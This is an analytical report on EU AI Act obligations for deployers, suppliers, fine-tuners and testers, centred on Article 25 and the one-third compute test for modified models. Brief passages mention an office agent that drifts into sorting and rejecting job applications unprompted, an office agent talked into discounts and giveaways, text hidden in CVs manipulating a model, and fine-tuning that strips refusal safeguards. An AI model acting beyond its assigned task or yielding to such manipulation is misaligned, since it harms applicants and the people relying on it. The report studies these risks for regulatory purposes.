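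Schnurr's university case seems easier, at least in part. Teachers use the assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the students' answers themselves. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, which drafting questions does not do. Sample solutions are less clear, because a mistake in one could lower the mark of every student who answered correctly. But the assistant doesn't receive the students' answers or personal data, and its output is the same for the whole class, so the university could arguably rely on the exemption for preparatory tasks. Schnurr leaves open whether either use is high-risk. If the assistant marked the answers, the university would find it much harder to argue that the use was not high-risk.

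The Act gives the least guidance on agents. Suppose an employee tells an office agent to clear a backlog in a shared inbox, and the agent finds job applications there, sorts them by apparent quality and drafts rejections. Nobody decided to use the agent for recruitment. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, because the rule is written for cases where someone changed the purpose. The employer connected the agent to the inbox and the vendor gave it the ability to act, but the Act has no rule for deciding which of them is the provider.

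The European Commission's draft treats linked agents as a single system only if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose, so this rule does not cover agents that drift into a high-risk use by accident. The passage on broadly marketed systems may cover more cases, since it applies in particular to high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The vendor of an agent that reads office email could probably foresee that the agent would come across job applications.

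*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found no AI Office guidance specific to agents as of early 2026. The paper argues that a provider should begin with a full inventory of what its agent does, which systems and data it accesses and whom it affects. It also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced.

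### How low should the threshold be?

The argument for a low threshold is that applicants need protection whatever software an employer uses. One of the European Commission's reasons for the Act is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer treated someone unfairly. That problem is at least as serious with a general assistant, which may not have been tested for hiring. A high threshold would also give employers a reason to choose an untested assistant over a tool that had passed a conformity assessment.

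Schnurr argues for a high threshold for treating a deployer as a provider. General-purpose systems are built for many uses, so a low threshold could turn a large number of deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. An HR department with a few chat licences would then need a quality management system and technical documentation for software it cannot inspect. Schnurr also wants routine updates to stay outside the definition of substantial modification, so that businesses are not afraid to improve their systems. As a safeguard, Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden.

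The case for protection is strongest for ranking and scoring, while the worry about ordinary users mostly concerns summaries and drafts. A threshold based on material influence over a decision about a person would separate many of these uses. In its advice to employers, McCann FitzGerald similarly distinguishes systems that influence someone's career prospects from those with a purely logistical or informational function. The threshold would not settle the agent case, where the dispute is about who is responsible.

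### Where the Commission's guidelines stand

The Commission has planned guidelines on most of these questions. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice reposted by the European Office of Cyprus, lists separate guidelines on value-chain responsibilities and substantial modification. The Commission said in December 2025 that the AI Office would develop several sets of guidelines during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*.

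| Guidelines | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Final since 2025 |
| High-risk classification | Draft of 19 May 2026; consultation closed on 23 July, no final version yet |
| Responsibilities along the value chain (Article 25) | In preparation, no published draft |
| Substantial modification | In preparation, no published draft |

Schnurr recommends that the guidelines on substantial modification list changes that do and do not qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical device software does. That guidance also has a flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant. Another possible template is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The draft defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act and works through examples of software updates. The AI Act guidelines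 could use its method but not its thresholds, because those concern only cybersecurity.

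## What help must suppliers give the maker of a high-risk system?

The maker of a high-risk system has to prove claims about software it did not write. In the hiring example, the software firm must test its ranking tool for accuracy and bias, but the model inside the tool runs on the model company's servers. The documentation under Article 53 helps only in part, because the required minimum does not include test results or known failures. Article 25 therefore also requires suppliers to help the maker, and the Omnibus rewrote that requirement in 2026.

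Paragraph 2 of the article requires a system's original provider to help any business that becomes its new provider by rebranding the system, substantially modifying it or giving it a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 4 requires the maker of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it, such as a model, a tool or a cloud service, to agree in writing on the help that the maker will get.

### What the Omnibus changed

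The table compares the 2024 wording with the text in force since 27 July 2026, which Osborne Clarke and the AI Act Service Desk reproduce.

| Rule | 2024 | Since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 2: basic duty | Cooperate closely; give necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance | Same |
| Paragraph 2: what this includes | No list | Technical documentation; known limitations and failure modes; targeted technical access, including for testing and validation |
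| Paragraph 2: what a vendor avoids by ruling out high-risk use | Handing over documentation | Cooperating and handing over documentation |
| Paragraph 4: suppliers that need a written agreement | Those supplying an AI system, tools, services, components or processes | Same, plus those supplying an AI model |
| Paragraph 4: open-source exception | Does not cover general-purpose models | Same |
| Paragraph 5: trade secrets | Refers to paragraphs 2 and 3 | Same |

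The Omnibus replaced the whole of paragraph 2, so the Service Desk marks all of it as amended, but the basic duty dates from 2024. The new list specifies what that duty includes "where relevant".

The first item is technical documentation "sufficient to assess compliance" with Article 16, which lists a high-risk provider's obligations. A vendor whose system was never high-risk had no reason to write such documentation, and the paragraph leaves unclear whether it must do so now. "Making available" suggests that the vendor only hands over what it has, but "sufficient" suggests that it must write more if that falls short.

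The second item, known limitations and failure modes, requires the vendor to pass on what it knows, but apparently doesn't require new tests. This is still more than Annex XII requires of model providers. The third is "targeted" technical access. The Act does not define technical access, which could mean a test account or a version of the system that stays the same while the new provider tests it. "Targeted" probably limits access to what a particular test needs, so a new provider could not expect to get the source code automatically.

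The Omnibus names models in paragraph 4, which removes any doubt that they are covered, but the 2024 text already implied this. It exempted open-source "components, other than general-purpose AI models", and that exception makes sense only if a model can be a component. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, discussed the 2024 wording before the Omnibus became law and also counted models as components. The sentence after the exemption lets the AI Office recommend voluntary contract terms for suppliers of "tools, services, components or processes", and it still doesn't mention models.

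None of the 47 recitals in the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation explains either change. Recital 88 of the original Act, which discusses suppliers of parts, remains the main official explanation of paragraph 4.

### Who asked for the change

Accounts of the amendment's origin conflict. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm A&O Shearman, lists it among provisions that first appeared in the trilogue, the negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which would mean that none of the three had asked for it beforehand. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported on 12 March, two weeks before the first trilogue, that Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and wanted to make breaches punishable.

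Bertuzzi's account is more convincing, partly because it was written at the time. The law firm's list also seems unreliable on the ban on "nudifier" apps, which it likewise describes as new in the trilogue. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note of 17 April, describes the compromise on that ban as reflecting the original Council text. The push on Article 25 therefore probably came from Parliament, and neither account suggests that the Commission had proposed it.

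The Council does not seem to have resisted much. Its note lists five political disputes for the second trilogue on 28 April, and Article 25 is not among them. By then the negotiators had agreed on most of the rest at technical level, and they reached a deal in early May.

Parliament got at least part of what Bertuzzi described. Paragraph 4 now names model suppliers, but paragraph 2, which lists the help in detail, binds only system providers.

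### When the duties start

The amended wording of Article 25 is already law, but nobody has to comply with it yet. The article is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it applies from the same dates as the other high-risk duties, which are December 2027 for hiring tools and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the software firm can ask its model company for help, but it can't rely on Article 25 to get it.

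Paragraph 4 covers only the help a maker needs to comply with the Act. The maker of an older, unchanged tool that is not subject to the high-risk duties could therefore demand little help from suppliers.

Some makers of physical products may never get these rights in full. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product safety laws already protect people equally well, and it may limit duties under Articles 17 to 25 in those cases. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the group of products that the Act's high-risk rules cover directly. The Commission must write many of those rules into the machinery law, but the recital that lists them does not mention Article 25. A machine maker that builds a model into a safety system may therefore have to rely on its contract to get the supplier's help.

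### Can a supplier opt out?

Paragraph 2 does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". A vendor of a general-purpose assistant can therefore avoid the duty by stating this clearly. The software firm could not use this exception against a retailer that rebrands its ranking tool, because the tool is already high-risk.

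Read literally, the exception cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the original provider's responsibility for the changed system. A vendor that forbade high-risk use would then be worse off than one that said nothing. That can hardly be the aim, and the exception's closing words mention only cooperation and documentation. In 2024 they mentioned only documentation, so a new provider could have argued that the vendor still owed it technical access. The Omnibus removed that argument by adding cooperation, so it made the duty easier to avoid as well as more specific.

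The Act does not specify how clear the statement must be. The Commission's draft position is that marketing can undo an exclusion in the terms of service. That position concerns a system's intended purpose, but the same reasoning would fit here, so a vendor that advertises its assistant to recruiters would not have clearly ruled out recruitment.

Paragraph 4 has no such exception. Schnurr argues that suppliers should nevertheless be able to rule out high-risk use of their products, for example in their terms of use. Under this proposal, a supplier would still owe help if it had a contract concerning the high-risk system and its conduct or the circumstances showed that it knew of and accepted the use.

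This is reasonable as policy, since a supplier can hardly plan for a use it has forbidden, but the text gives it less support. When lawmakers rewrote both paragraphs in 2026, they widened the exception in one and added none to the other. The gap may matter less than it seems, because paragraph 4 does not force anyone to sell to makers of high-risk systems. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a model whose terms forbid it has broken its contract and is in a weak position to demand help.

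A vendor of a complete system may come under both paragraphs, since paragraph 4 lists AI systems among what a supplier can provide. If the vendor has used the exception in paragraph 2, applying paragraph 4 to the same sale would make the exception nearly useless. A court might well treat paragraph 2 as the special rule for that situation, but nothing in the article states this.

### Open-source suppliers and trade secrets

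The open-source exception in paragraph 4 covers volunteers who publish, for example, a program for extracting text from CVs, but not publishers of general-purpose models. Article 53(2) may exempt such a publisher from documenting the model for downstream providers, but paragraph 4 still requires a written agreement with each business that puts the model into a high-risk system. Anyone can download an open-source model, so the publisher may not know who those businesses are. A licence that describes the available help might count as the written agreement, but the Act has no provision confirming this.

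A narrow open-source model, such as one that only recognises job titles, is probably still exempt, because the exception covers all open-source components other than general-purpose models.

Paragraph 5 protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 3 determines when a product manufacturer counts as the provider and does not require anyone to disclose anything. Paragraph 5 leaves out paragraph 4, which does involve disclosure. This looks like a numbering mistake, and the Omnibus did not correct it.

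The omission is unlikely to force a model company to disclose its secrets, although a software firm could argue that the company must disclose whatever the firm needs to "fully comply". As Schnurr notes, recital 88 states that suppliers' help should not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. A recital cannot override an article, but it can guide the reading of a word like "necessary". The supplier can also insist on confidentiality when negotiating the agreement.

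### Long supply chains

Paragraph 4 is easiest to apply when one firm buys directly from another. Schnurr's paper is mostly about harder cases. In one, a business builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose assistant whose vendor uses another company's model, as Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's GPT. The business has a contract with the assistant's vendor but may have none with the model company.

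Each supplier could give information directly to the maker of the high-risk system or pass it to the next company in the chain. The wording of paragraph 4 suggests direct dealings, because it mentions only the maker and "the third party". Schnurr prefers the chain, since a maker may not know all the suppliers. Recital 88 gives some support to the chain reading by referring to parts "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which suggests parts that the maker put there.

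Schnurr acknowledges a weakness in this chain. Article 25(4) largely leaves open what the model company owes the assistant's vendor, who is not the maker of the high-risk system. The information therefore reaches the maker only if every contract along the way provides for it. If the maker dealt directly with the model company, it would at least have a legal claim against that company, even if the claim was hard to use.

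The written agreement is even harder to arrange for agents, because no maker can sign one with every website that an agent might visit. An agent that screens applicants might use a search engine, and the search company would not know that it had become a supplier to a high-risk system. Many such services are free to use but not open-source, so the open-source exception does not cover them.

Schnurr therefore proposes that suppliers should owe help only if they have a direct contract with the maker "concerning that system", a condition that the Act's article does not contain. This solves the problem of the search engine, but it may exempt too many other suppliers. The software firm probably accepted the model company's standard API terms, which don't mention a ranking tool. If those terms do not "concern" the tool, the model company owes no help under paragraph 4, even though its model affects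 every ranking.

Another of Schnurr's tests seems more suitable. Schnurr would consider how much the supplier's part influences the risks of the finished system when judging whether a request is reasonable. By that measure, a model company would owe a lot of help, while a search engine that the agent occasionally consults would owe little, regardless of their contracts.

The paper belongs to the same CERRE series as Schnurr's work on evolving systems and discloses the same support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. A narrow duty would suit a large supplier such as Microsoft, so the proposed limits are worth checking against the text. But Schnurr also makes points that go against suppliers' interests, finding that a supplier covered by paragraph 4 cannot contract out of the duty and warning that unequal bargaining power may prevent fair agreements.

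Schnurr also wants contracts to set out what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide information, and recommends that the AI Office publish guidance on what suppliers should share for each high-risk duty. The guidance should use real supply chains as examples and leave companies free to comply in other ways. Schnurr reports that makers of AI systems are already asking their suppliers for clarity, and that the delay in technical standards has made it harder for suppliers to answer.

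### What the software firm could ask for

The software firm buys access to a model, so it must rely on paragraph 4. It can request only what it needs to comply with the Act. It could ask how often the model misreads CVs in Polish, but probably not how much electricity the training used. The table shows how the kinds of information that Schnurr identifies apply to the ranking tool.

| The firm's duty | What it could ask the model company |
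|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Have you found a risk of discrimination, and what did you do about it? |
| Data governance (Article 10) | What checks for bias did you run on the training data, and what gaps did you find? |
| Logging (Article 12) | Do you keep logs of our tool's requests, and can we see them if we suspect a problem? |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | How does performance vary between languages? Can text hidden in a CV manipulate the model? |
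| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Will you warn us before you change the model, and tell us about newly discovered faults? |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Has the model caused incidents in other companies' products? |

Several of these questions go beyond the Annex XII documentation. One is the question about bias checks, because the GPAI code's documentation form reserves that information for the authorities. Schnurr suggests starting with the form and adding what each high-risk duty requires.

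Schnurr treats source code, internal documents and model weights as potential trade secrets, so the firm is unlikely to get those. Test results could reveal weaknesses to competitors or attackers, but the firm may need them to show that its tool is accurate. Schnurr proposes sharing them under a confidentiality agreement.

Schnurr suggests that an independent third party could verify the most sensitive information, such as details of security flaws, without passing it on. The parties could arrange this by contract. Sending the information to a regulator instead would be harder to reconcile with paragraph 4, under which the supplier owes its duty to the maker of the system.

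The agreement should also require the model company to report new faults and planned changes without being asked, because the firm cannot ask about a fault it has never heard of. It should cover incidents with particular care, because Article 73 does not require suppliers to help investigate them. If the ranking tool is found to have rejected older applicants unlawfully, the model company has to help only as far as Article 25(4) and the agreement require.

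If the firm had built its tool on a finished assistant, it could invoke paragraph 2 and its list, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Oddly, the buyer of a model lacks the express right to hear about known failures that the buyer of an assistant has. The firm could argue that "necessary" information means much the same in both paragraphs, since both also provide for technical access and other assistance. The model company would reply that lawmakers put the list in only one of them.

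Paragraph 4 sets no deadline for an agreement and supplies no default terms if the parties fail to reach one. The software firm remains responsible for its tool in the meantime, and it must still meet every high-risk requirement if the model company refuses to answer its questions. It would then have to find the answers through its own tests or switch to another model. The firm will usually have the most leverage before it chooses a model.

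## When does fine-tuning make a business a model provider?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on far fewer examples than its maker used. It adjusts the model's weights so that the model does a particular job better or answers in a particular style.

The software firm in the hiring example might fine-tune a model on old applications and recruiters' decisions, so that its tool ranks CVs more like recruiters do. The firm is already the provider of a high-risk system and stays responsible for the tool whether or not it changes the model. But fine-tuning could also make it the provider of a general-purpose model, which would bring documentation and copyright duties.

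The Act's articles do not specify when fine-tuning makes a business a model provider. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 25's test for a substantial modification does not fit general-purpose models, because they have no intended purpose. Recital 97 mentions that businesses may fine-tune models "into new models" but does not specify when a fine-tuned model counts as new. Soon after the Act's adoption, *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* (Bertuzzi, 2024) identified a potential for "scope creep" in the recitals, because so many companies adapt models to their own needs.

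### The one-third test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat a business that modifies someone else's model as a model provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

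The test applies only to businesses other than the original model company, whose own further training does not create a new model. Who modifies the model is less clear when a customer fine-tunes it through an API, because the customer supplies the examples but the model company runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor. The software firm might therefore not count as the modifier.

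A business can also change how a product behaves without changing the model, by rewriting the product's standing instructions or letting it search company documents. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, found that the unclear boundary between models and systems makes it hard to tell which one a business has modified. The paper proposes defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an input and output interface. Under that definition, fine-tuning changes the model, while new instructions or document search change only the system. The Act does not contain this definition, but the one-third test gives the same result for these examples because neither instructions nor searches use training compute.

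### A worked example

For many large language models, the Commission accepts 6 × parameters × tokens as an approximation of training compute. Tokens are the words or word fragments a model processes, and 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token.

Suppose that the software firm downloads a model with 70 billion parameters, which its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens.

- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
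- One-third threshold: 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP
- Fine-tuning all the weights on 1 billion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The fine-tuning would use one five-thousandth of the threshold compute, on a billion tokens, or a million CVs at 1,000 tokens each. At the chip speed and utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples, it would take about 240 hours on a single H100 chip, compared with about 1.2 million hours to reach the threshold.

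The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the model's size does not affect how many tokens are needed. A business that trains all the weights reaches the threshold after processing a third as many tokens as the original training did, here 5 trillion. Each pass over the same text counts. The guidelines do not state whether a firm that fine-tunes every month must add the runs together, but at a billion tokens a month, the combined runs would take more than 400 years to reach the threshold.

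The firm may not know how much compute the original training took. Under the GPAI code's documentation form, providers disclose that figure only to the authorities, and many companies do not publish it. If the firm cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of one of its general thresholds. The table applies the three possible thresholds to a model with 70 billion parameters.

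| What the firm knows about the original model | Threshold | Tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 trillion |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 79 billion |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 7.9 trillion |

A firm that doesn't know the original model's training compute faces a threshold 63 times lower in this example, because the substitute figure assumes that the model only just qualifies as general-purpose. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would still use only about one-eightieth of the compute needed to reach that lower threshold. A firm near the threshold has some leeway, because the Commission accepts estimates that are, in the firm's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments does not count towards the total.

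Almost no customer does enough fine-tuning to become a provider today. The Commission expected few modifications to meet its compute criterion in 2025 and described the criterion as primarily forward-looking. The most likely exceptions are AI developers that continue training another company's open model on a very large scale. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, cites an estimate that training after the initial run may have made up 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 model. A company that did the same share of training on someone else's base model would use two-thirds as much compute as the original training, which would make it a provider.

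In distillation, a business trains a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Hacker and Holweg argue that this generally produces a new model, especially when the business is not the company that developed the larger one. The business would then be the developer of its own model and could not rely on the one-third test. It would be a model provider if the smaller model was general-purpose and the business placed it on the market.

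### What the new provider owes

If fine-tuning did make the software firm a model provider, its duties would be limited to the modification, because the European Commission follows recital 109. The firm would add information about its changes to the existing technical documentation for the authorities and downstream providers. Its copyright policy and public training summary would cover only the data it used for the modification. A firm based outside the EU would also have to appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applied.

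A business below the threshold has none of these duties. Its customers may therefore have documentation for the original model but nothing about how the fine-tuning changed it. The high-risk rules will fill much of that gap for a ranking tool, but they do not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

A business that modifies a model with systemic risk takes on many more duties if it uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, a third is at least 3.3 × 10^24, more than half of what it took to train the whole model in the example. Any company that uses that much compute is a large AI developer. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has the most advanced capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission, estimate the compute, explain the method and meet all the extra duties for such models. The Commission's reason is that the original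 provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a change will affect the risks.

The guidelines explain how to limit documentation to the modification, but not how to limit a risk assessment to it. That would be hard, because safety tests measure the behaviour of the whole model.

The guidelines also leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's April 2025 consultation document had a second trigger, which applied when the original training and the modification together first exceeded 10^25 FLOP. They supported it because it stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing the training among themselves. The final guidelines omit it. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the second company's compute is only 22% of the original. The numerical test therefore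 does not make it a model provider, although the Commission could still find that the model's systemic risk has changed significantly.

### Becoming a model provider without changing the model

A business can become a model provider without any fine-tuning if the model's maker has kept the model out of the EU. Suppose an American company supplies a model to the software firm's New York office, and the firm builds it into a tool that it sells in Europe. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the tool goes on sale there. The American company would normally be the model provider, even if it never dealt with a European customer.

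If the American company has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use inside products meant for the EU, the software firm is the model provider instead.

A business that becomes the provider of a model whose licence excludes the EU has heavier duties than one that meets the one-third test. Recital 109 limits the duties of a business that modifies a model, but this business has not modified one. It would presumably owe the full documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data it has never seen. Only the company that kept the model out of the EU market could supply that information. The open-source exemption is unlikely to help, because a licence that excludes the EU does not let everyone use the model freely. If the model has systemic risk, the business takes on the duties for that too. It may also be in breach of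 the licence. Most businesses would benefit more from checking the licence for territorial limits than from calculating how much compute their fine-tuning used.

Hacker and Holweg suggest that a business could also become a model provider through rebranding, by analogy with the rule for high-risk systems. In their example, a firm that offers its staff a tool built on GPT-4 becomes the model's provider if it calls the tool "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it calls it "UnicornGPT", which does not include the firm's name. The guidelines do not include this route, and it fits poorly with Article 3(3), which requires a provider to have developed the model, or had it developed, as well as putting its name on it.

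### Is compute the right measure?

The main objection to the one-third test is that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's behaviour. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which light fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in ways its developers did not expect. Someone can also alter the weights that make a model refuse dangerous requests, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model.

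Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. The resulting chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the Act's rules for such systems do not apply. The company that built the original model did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it. Unless the organisation counts as a model provider, nobody has to assess the chatbot's risks. They use this case to argue that the Act must cover some fine-tuning. It is also a reason not to set a high compute threshold, because a harmful dataset can be small enough that training on it would fall below the threshold.

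One way to close the gap would be to treat every fine-tuned model as significantly changed until tests show otherwise. Hacker and Holweg think this fits the Act's logic but would overburden small firms. They propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A business would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or the review found a major new risk. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the review, unlike fine-tuning on data known to be heavily biased. The review would also cover changes that use no training compute, such as connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files.

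This would catch cases that a FLOP count misses, but each business would have to judge for itself what counts as a major risk, and could become a model provider without realising it if it judged wrongly. The duties that come with provider status are also not always useful. For a model without systemic risk, the business would mainly have to document its changes, which would not fix a missing safeguard. Hacker and Holweg accept a similar point about a maintenance assistant that searches outdated manuals. They think liability law gives better incentives in that case than the rules on models. Their proposal is most convincing for models with systemic risk, because providers of those models must reduce the risks they find.

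Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. They wrote their study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and the study does not represent the Commission's position. Their preferred method scores the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and adds up the sizes of the differences to get a distance between the models. If fine-tuning raised one score by two points, lowered another by one and left the rest unchanged, the distance would be three. A distance above a set threshold would indicate a new model.

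The study also describes a finer measure, which compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Its score runs from −1 for perfect disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It can detect changes in a narrow field, but the result depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure and regard setting one as a policy decision.

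The study's preferred method may miss the problem that worries critics of the compute test, because a model that has lost its safeguards can be exactly as capable as before but more likely to help with something dangerous. The study acknowledges that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leaves finding a way to measure tendencies to future work.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using compute as a simpler substitute for testing. They note that removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects. They recommend experiments that apply common modifications at different strengths and check whether compute or another simple measure predicts the change in behaviour. The Commission's guidelines cite no such experiments to support the one-third figure.

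The Commission defends its compute threshold mostly on practical grounds. It accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but a business can estimate it without testing the model. Setting the threshold relative to the original model's training compute treats large and small models alike, because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to involve a lot of new data, which makes a new copyright policy and training summary worthwhile. In its FAQ, the Commission adds that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden.

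These are good reasons to use a number as a first filter, but they do not show that changes below it are harmless. The guidelines leave some room to cover harmful changes below it, because the underlying test is whthe change is significant and the one-third figure is only indicative. A business that deliberately removed the safeguards from a model with systemic risk could not be sure of staying outside the rules, even if it stayed below that figure. The FAQ is less flexible and says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third.

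A business that stays below the guidelines' threshold can still face claims for damages, because the guidelines concern only the AI Act. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts could hold such a business liable under national law. Zhang's *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* proposes a separate liability framework, arguing that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and risks and is more than ordinary use.

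### Has the threshold changed?

There is no sign of a revision as of early December 2026. The European Commission's FAQ still gave the one-third figure in April 2026, and *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, still relied on the July 2025 guidelines in June. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a 30 July survey of the Omnibus and recent guidance, mentions no change for businesses that modify models.

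The Commission has said that its approach may change as companies use more compute to modify models. It could lower the one-third threshold or add a test of behaviour without new legislation, because the threshold appears only in its guidelines.

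## Who has to test the model, and who has to test the product?

Fine-tuning rarely turns the software firm into a model provider, but the firm still has to show that its ranking tool works. The company that trained the model may also have to run tests, for different reasons.

| Who | Testing duty | Articles | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to find and reduce systemic risks | 55 | August 2025 for new models |
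| Provider of any other general-purpose model | No compulsory tests; document the testing process and its results | 53(1)(a) | August 2025 for new models |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Test the product against metrics set in advance; use suitable data; show accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; complete the conformity assessment | 9, 10, 15, 43 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Provider of any other system | No specific testing duty | None | Not applicable |
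| Deployer of a high-risk system | No tests before use, but must monitor the system | 26 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 53 presupposes that providers of models without systemic risk evaluate them, but it does not prescribe any tests. A firm that builds on such a model therefore cannot assume that anyone has tested it for anything in particular, although most commercial providers publish some benchmark scores.

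### What the model company looks for

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Systemic risks are EU-wide harms that stem from the most capable models. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do things it should not.

The safety and security chapter of the GPAI code sets out how companies that sign it must do this. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They can use question sets, practical tasks and "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's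 help.

Signatories compare the results with limits they set beforehand in their own safety frameworks, and they normally also have to bring in independent evaluators. They report the results to the AI Office but publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a maker of hiring software may see very little.

### Why a tested model is not a tested product

Those evaluations are a poor guide to whether a hiring tool is fair. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still score a woman's CV below an identical one from a man. Signatories consider fundamental rights, but they look for effects across society rather than in one employer's shortlist.

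The model company also tests without an intended purpose in mind, because a general-purpose model has none. An error rate that is harmless in a tool for drafting emails may be unacceptable in one that decides who gets an interview.

A model test also doesn't cover the rest of the product. The ranking tool has a text extractor for CVs, a prompt that describes what the employer wants, and a cut-off score for the shortlist. If the text extractor scrambles a two-column CV, the applicant will get a low score however good the model is.

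Results from one setting can carry over badly to another, as in an experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office. Claude lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. A later version with improved models and better oversight tools did much better there. When the Wall Street Journal tried that version in its own offices, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

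This is one anecdote, and models have improved a great deal since. But the software firm takes a similar risk whenever it relies on someone else's tests.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit AI agents poorly. They find that robustness comes closest to the real concern but is hard to achieve in practice. A ranking tool is easier to test because it produces one kind of output that the firm can compare with recruiters' judgements.

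### What the maker of a high-risk product must show

Article 9(6) to (8), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires the provider to test the system, both to choose measures that reduce risk and to ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. The provider can test at any point in development but must always test before sale. It may also test in real-world conditions under the rules in Article 60.

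The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A firm that chose its metric after seeing the results could pick the one that made its product look best. For the ranking tool, the firm might decide in advance that it must shortlist at least 90% of the applicants that a panel of recruiters would shortlist. The Act sets no such figures. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

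One proposal for setting a figure comes from Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, which presents software that runs 43 compliance checks as part of a company's release process. For robustness, the pass mark is the higher of two numbers:

pass mark = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, later, a standard. Suppose the software firm documented that its tool resists 95% of attempted manipulations, the tolerated drop is three points, and the floor is 90%. The pass mark is then 92%. If the firm had claimed only 91%, subtracting three points would give 88%, so the floor would apply and the pass mark would be 90%.

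The formula puts the chosen numbers on record, where an inspector can challenge them, though Paul and Nandy acknowledge that it does not make the choice objective. Its weak point is the floor, because a firm that claims little is held to a low standard unless the floor is demanding, and a general benchmark may provide no useful information about how well a system ranks job applicants.

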